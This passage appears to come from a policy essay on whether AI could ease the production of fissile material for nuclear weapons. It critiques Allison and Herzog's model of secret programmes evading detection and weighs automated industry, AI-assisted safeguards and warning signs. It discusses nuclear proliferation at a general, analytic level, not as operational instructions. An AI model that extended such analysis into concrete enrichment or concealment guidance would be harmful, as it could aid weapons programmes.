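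Specialised equipment would be easier to make at home if AI could run the machine tools or 3D printers. Allison and Herzog think this combination could undermine export controls on parts. But builders would still need high-quality metal as well as a design file, and a fast-spinning machine has to be nearly free of defects, which engineers can confirm only by testing it.

Physics sets a lower limit on how much feed material an enrichment plant needs. Natural uranium is 0.711 percent uranium-235, and one significant quantity of HEU contains 25 kg of uranium-235, so even a plant that wasted none would need 25 kg ÷ 0.00711, or about 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium. Real plants need 5 or 6 tonnes. Most governments that have wanted a bomb had enough uranium, so this limit is not usually a major obstacle.

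Energy is a firmer barrier to plutonium production than to uranium enrichment. A reactor gives off a megawatt-day or so of heat for each gram of plutonium it produces, and software can do little to change that. The theoretical minimum energy for separating one significant quantity of HEU from natural uranium is less than half a kilowatt-hour, while a centrifuge plant uses about 270,000 kilowatt-hours. Better enrichment methods are therefore physically possible, but centrifuges already use so little electricity that further savings would hardly help anyone build or hide a plant.

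AI would shorten some stages of a programme but have little effect on others, which limits how much time it could save. Brazil took eight years to enrich uranium in its own centrifuges, and Kemp found that countries took two years on average to complete a simple centrifuge design. If AI reduced those two years to two months, an eight-year programme would still take more than six. The saving would be much larger if AI also prevented the breakdowns and false starts of the later years. Once a plant is running, its capacity limits how fast it can produce HEU, regardless of the quality of AI's advice.

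AI's most serious effect may be to make secret programmes harder to detect. Defectors, opposition groups, spies and purchases revealed most of the secret plants of recent decades. If AI let a programme use fewer employees and foreign suppliers, investigators would have less of this evidence. AI would not hide a reactor's heat, but a centrifuge plant gives off little heat, so people and purchases are already the main clues to its existence.

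AI use can also create new evidence of proliferation. A company that runs a model on its own computers can see what users ask, much as a supplier of machine parts can see what customers order. Companies can't see what users ask open-weight models, which anyone can download and run themselves. Allison and Herzog want export controls to cover models that users could adapt for proliferation.

### Who would gain most

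AI would help a non-state group least with producing fissile material, because the group would still need tonnes of uranium and a plant that could operate undisturbed for months, usually on territory that some government controls. AI might help the group more with a weapon's other parts or with theft.

AI could greatly help a state that has money but few engineers. By coaching inexperienced staff, an AI system might have helped Libya get its twenty complete centrifuges running. But twenty were far too few to make a bomb's worth of HEU, so Libya would still have needed to buy the 10,000 it ordered from Khan.

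A very poor state would benefit less from AI, because it may also lack reliable electricity, machine shops and foreign currency. North Korea is poor but has a large arms industry, and it did well with much the same equipment that Libya failed to use successfully. Industrial experience is therefore a better guide than national income to how much a state would benefit.

Industrial states have the least to learn. If Kemp is right, most of them could already build simple centrifuges unaided and refrain for political reasons. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced members of the NPT that know the whole process of making nuclear fuel but have not built weapons. AI could shorten the time such a country needs to build a bomb once it decides to, which would leave other governments less time to respond. A country with a large stock of separated plutonium, such as Japan, is already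 past the production barrier.

### Allison and Herzog's model

Allison and Herzog have tried to quantify the race between hiding nuclear programmes and finding them. They give evasion (P) a starting score of 20 and detection (D) a starting score of 50. They call the difference, P − D, the Relative Advantage Index. It starts at −30, in favour of detection.

Evasion follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 120:

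P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is the number of years from 2025 and g is the growth rate. Allison and Herzog try three values of g. Evasion at first doubles about every 36 months in "Limited AI", every 25 months in "Disruptive AI", and every 7 months in "Transformative AI". Detection rises by 5 points after three years and by another 4 after seven, because they think governments improve it in occasional steps.

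The chance that a secret programme escapes detection depends on the gap between the scores:

chance of escape = 0.9 / (1 + e^(−0.4(P − D)))

It can never exceed 90 percent, because they assume outsiders always have at least a 10 percent chance of noticing. Finally, they assume governments start secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. They get this rate by giving each of the ten advanced states a 0.5 percent chance a year, and they find that the number of secret programmes uncovered since 1991 supports a similar rate.

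The expected number of undetected attempts over ten years is 0.17 with Limited AI, 0.26 with Disruptive AI and 0.40 with Transformative AI. Each figure is the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt goes undetected, added up over the decade. An expected number of 0.40 corresponds to a 33 percent chance of at least one undetected attempt in that time.

#### Why the results come out as they do

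The highest possible result from this version of the model is 10 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.45, however good AI becomes. The chance of escape also jumps from almost nothing to almost 90 percent within a few points of the moment when evasion overtakes detection. The answer is therefore close to 0.045 multiplied by the years remaining after that moment:

| AI growth | Year in which evasion overtakes detection | 0.045 × years remaining | Published result |
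| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited | 6.3 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Disruptive | 4.4 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Transformative | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The 0.40 mostly follows from the assumption that evasion will overtake detection after about thirteen months. No measurement of concealment supports that timing. The seven-month doubling time comes from general progress in AI. Applying it to secret nuclear programmes raises the evasion score from 20 to 105 in three years, though few governments could build a plant in that time, let alone learn to hide one.

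The formula's estimate for today is also doubtful. With a gap of 30 points, it gives a secret programme about a 1 in 180,000 chance of escaping detection, yet Iran's enrichment programme stayed secret for more than 15 years. Allison and Herzog say they chose the slope of the curve to match the IAEA's aim of detecting about 90 percent of significant diversions, but on their curve a 90 percent chance of detection corresponds to a gap of only 5 points. If the chance of escaping were a steady 10 percent, the same rate of attempts would give 0.05 undetected attempts in a decade with no help from AI.

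Allison and Herzog also test a "moonshot", in which governments raise the detection score to 82 within six years. This cuts the result almost to zero with Limited AI and halves it with Disruptive AI, but lowers it only from 0.40 to 0.39 with Transformative AI. They conclude that detection alone is not enough if AI progresses very fast. That conclusion follows largely from the limits they chose, since the evasion score can rise to 120 while the detection score stops at 82.

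#### Adding opportunism

In another version of the model, more governments try to build a bomb once they think they can hide the attempt. The rate of attempts can rise as much as fourfold when evasion is far ahead of detection. This raises the Transformative AI result from 0.40 to 1.44, which means a 76 percent chance of at least one undetected attempt. The inputs printed in the paper give about 1.34, but the difference is too small to matter here.

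The idea is reasonable, since fear of discovery probably deters some governments. But Allison and Herzog say they had no precedent for their numbers and chose them for plausibility. Nearly all of the increase comes from multiplying the number of attempts by up to four. Political decisions are also unlikely to follow a technology score so closely. Many countries that could build centrifuges decades ago never tried to build a bomb.

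Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organise the problem, not to predict the future. It is useful for thinking about timing, because an early improvement in detection protects more years than a late one. It is less useful for understanding fissile material, because they represent material limits only through the ceiling of 120 and count an undetected attempt as a success whether or not it ever produces HEU or plutonium.

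### Industry that builds itself

AI advice alone seems unlikely to remove the barrier. A more serious possibility is that AI takes over research and engineering while robots take over factory and construction work, including making more robots and machine tools. Output could then grow without a larger skilled workforce. Some writers on AI call this an "industrial explosion".

The effect would depend on how quickly such an industry could copy itself. If it doubled its equipment every year, it would be about a thousand times larger after ten years, which would change what almost any country with access to the machines could build. If it doubled every five years, it would be only four times larger after ten years, which would be more like the fast industrial growth of the past.

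A weapons-scale centrifuge plant is small by industrial standards, so the owner of an automated industry could build one as a sideline even if that industry weren't enormous. The shortage of engineers, which has held back many programmes, would largely disappear. Export controls on parts would also lose much of their effect, because a general-purpose factory could make the parts from ordinary materials. Automated research might also find a better enrichment process. The main barrier would then be control over the factories, the AI that runs them, and the uranium.

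The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants did not want inspectors to have to judge an owner's intentions. A factory that can make almost anything creates that problem across all of industry. Inspectors would do better to track uranium, which would still have few uses outside nuclear energy and weapons.

#### How fast it could happen

Recent progress in software is weak evidence about this scenario, because a program can test thousands of variations in a day, while a machine shop has to cut, fit and test real metal. No company is publicly known to run a factory complex that can reproduce all its own machinery without human labour. Bearings, chips, motors and special alloys have long supply chains, and a shortage of any one could slow the rest.

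The Manhattan Project gives a rough idea of what abundant labour and talent can do. With some 125,000 people and almost unlimited money, the United States took three years to produce its first significant quantity of fissile material. Automated industry might give other countries similar resources, and they would already know which methods work. About three years therefore seems a reasonable guess for an early version of this scenario, compared with eight to twelve years for South Africa and Pakistan. A much shorter time would require machines that build and test plants far faster than people can.

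Governments would probably also try to control an industry this important. The first countries to have it may well be the United States and China, which already have nuclear weapons. They could sell robots and AI services on conditions, as they once sold reactors, and withdraw support from customers who misused them. This leverage would probably be temporary, since others could steal the technology, as Khan stole Urenco's centrifuge designs.

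Exports of general-purpose robots would be harder to restrict than exports of centrifuges, because every country would want robots for ordinary work. Once a government had a complete and self-sufficient set of robots, its supplier could no longer cut it off. In that situation, the barrier to making fissile material could collapse for a middle-income state, but this requires much more than a model that gives good technical advice.

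### Montgomery's doubts

According to Allison and Herzog's summary, Montgomery expects states to struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes. Complicated equipment, a lack of tacit knowledge and weak institutions slowed earlier programmes, and buying better tools does not fix poor management.

Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because it is general-purpose and already in wide commercial use, so most states will have people who know how to use it. They compare this with Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of the country's military drone operations.

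The comparison supports only part of their case. Ukraine's pilots could practise openly with cheap drones and learn from each crash. A secret enrichment team has few machines and little uranium to waste, and it cannot easily ask outsiders for help. Widespread experience with AI should make it easier to use AI for design and analysis, but it won't give a country experience of running a chemical plant or a cascade. Montgomery's doubts therefore remain persuasive for the next few years, though they would be much less so if a state could buy AI and robots that did most of the organising and practical work.

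### AI on the detection side

Analysts already use AI to look for nuclear activity. Allison and Herzog describe programs that examine satellite images, and national intelligence agencies use pattern recognition to search trade, financial and shipping records for illicit purchases. The organisation preparing to monitor the nuclear test ban uses machine learning to help tell explosions from earthquakes. The IAEA is trying out AI for remote monitoring and inspections, including "digital twins", computer models of a plant that can show when the plant isn't running as its operator has declared.

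These tools should help most where data is already plentiful. An AI system can watch every hour of footage from a safeguards camera or compare each new image of Yongbyon with all the earlier ones, and the IAEA has too few staff to do either as thoroughly. Early attempts to combine heat-sensing satellites with AI look promising, according to Allison and Herzog, but fully automatic detection remains difficult because states disguise their sites.

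Finding an unknown centrifuge plant is harder because its emissions and appearance reveal so little. If a country had 100,000 ordinary industrial buildings and one secret plant, a program that correctly cleared 99.9 percent of the ordinary buildings would still flag about 100 of them. An intelligence agency with other information could manage a list of that length, but inspectors could hardly demand access to all 100 buildings. Better analysis is therefore most useful when combined with other evidence, such as a defector's tip, a suspicious purchase or a missing quantity of uranium.

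Institutions may be a bigger obstacle than technology. Allison and Herzog warn that concerns about sovereignty, commercial secrecy and testing can leave a promising method unused for years. They propose a joint programme of governments, inspection agencies and companies, with prizes for new tools and trials by volunteer states. The programme seems worthwhile even if their model exaggerates the threat, because the IAEA's workload is growing.

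Cheap robots would help inspectors as well as proliferators. Reprocessing used fuel releases krypton-85, which inspectors can detect in air samples. Searching a large country for secret reprocessing might take 50 samples a day, which automated aircraft and laboratories could make affordable. AI is therefore more likely to make secret plutonium production harder and secret centrifuge enrichment easier. Allison and Herzog combine all detection into one score, which hides this difference.

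Analysis, even with better software, cannot replace inspectors' physical access to nuclear material. Inspectors have not verified Iran's 60 percent enriched uranium since June 2025 because they cannot reach it.

### Signs that the barrier is weakening

Exam scores and benchmark results say little about whether AI is making fissile material easier to produce. Evidence from real plants and workshops would be more informative:

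- **Faster civilian projects.** Enrichment companies want to build plants quickly and cheaply, and they work in the open. If new plants began to take half as long, with far fewer engineers, a weapons programme could probably save time too. The laser plant planned for Paducah, with a target of 2030, is one project to watch.
- **Beginners succeeding with hard equipment.** Researchers could test whether inexperienced teams with AI can get unfamiliar but harmless industrial machinery running reliably. Success would weaken the argument from tacit knowledge more than any written test.
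- **Factories that reproduce their own tools.** The share of a robot factory's equipment that it can make itself, and the time it takes to double, would show how close an industrial explosion is.
- **Newcomers moving faster.** A country with little nuclear experience that got a cascade running in two or three years would be a clear break with the record of Pakistan, Iran and Libya.
- **Later discoveries.** If governments began to find secret plants only after they had produced a significant quantity, concealment would be gaining on detection.

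The last two signs would come late, possibly after a state had made enough material for a weapon. Tracking civilian construction times and robot factories could give several years' more warning. AI companies could add to that warning by testing their models on industrial engineering as carefully as they now test them on AI research.
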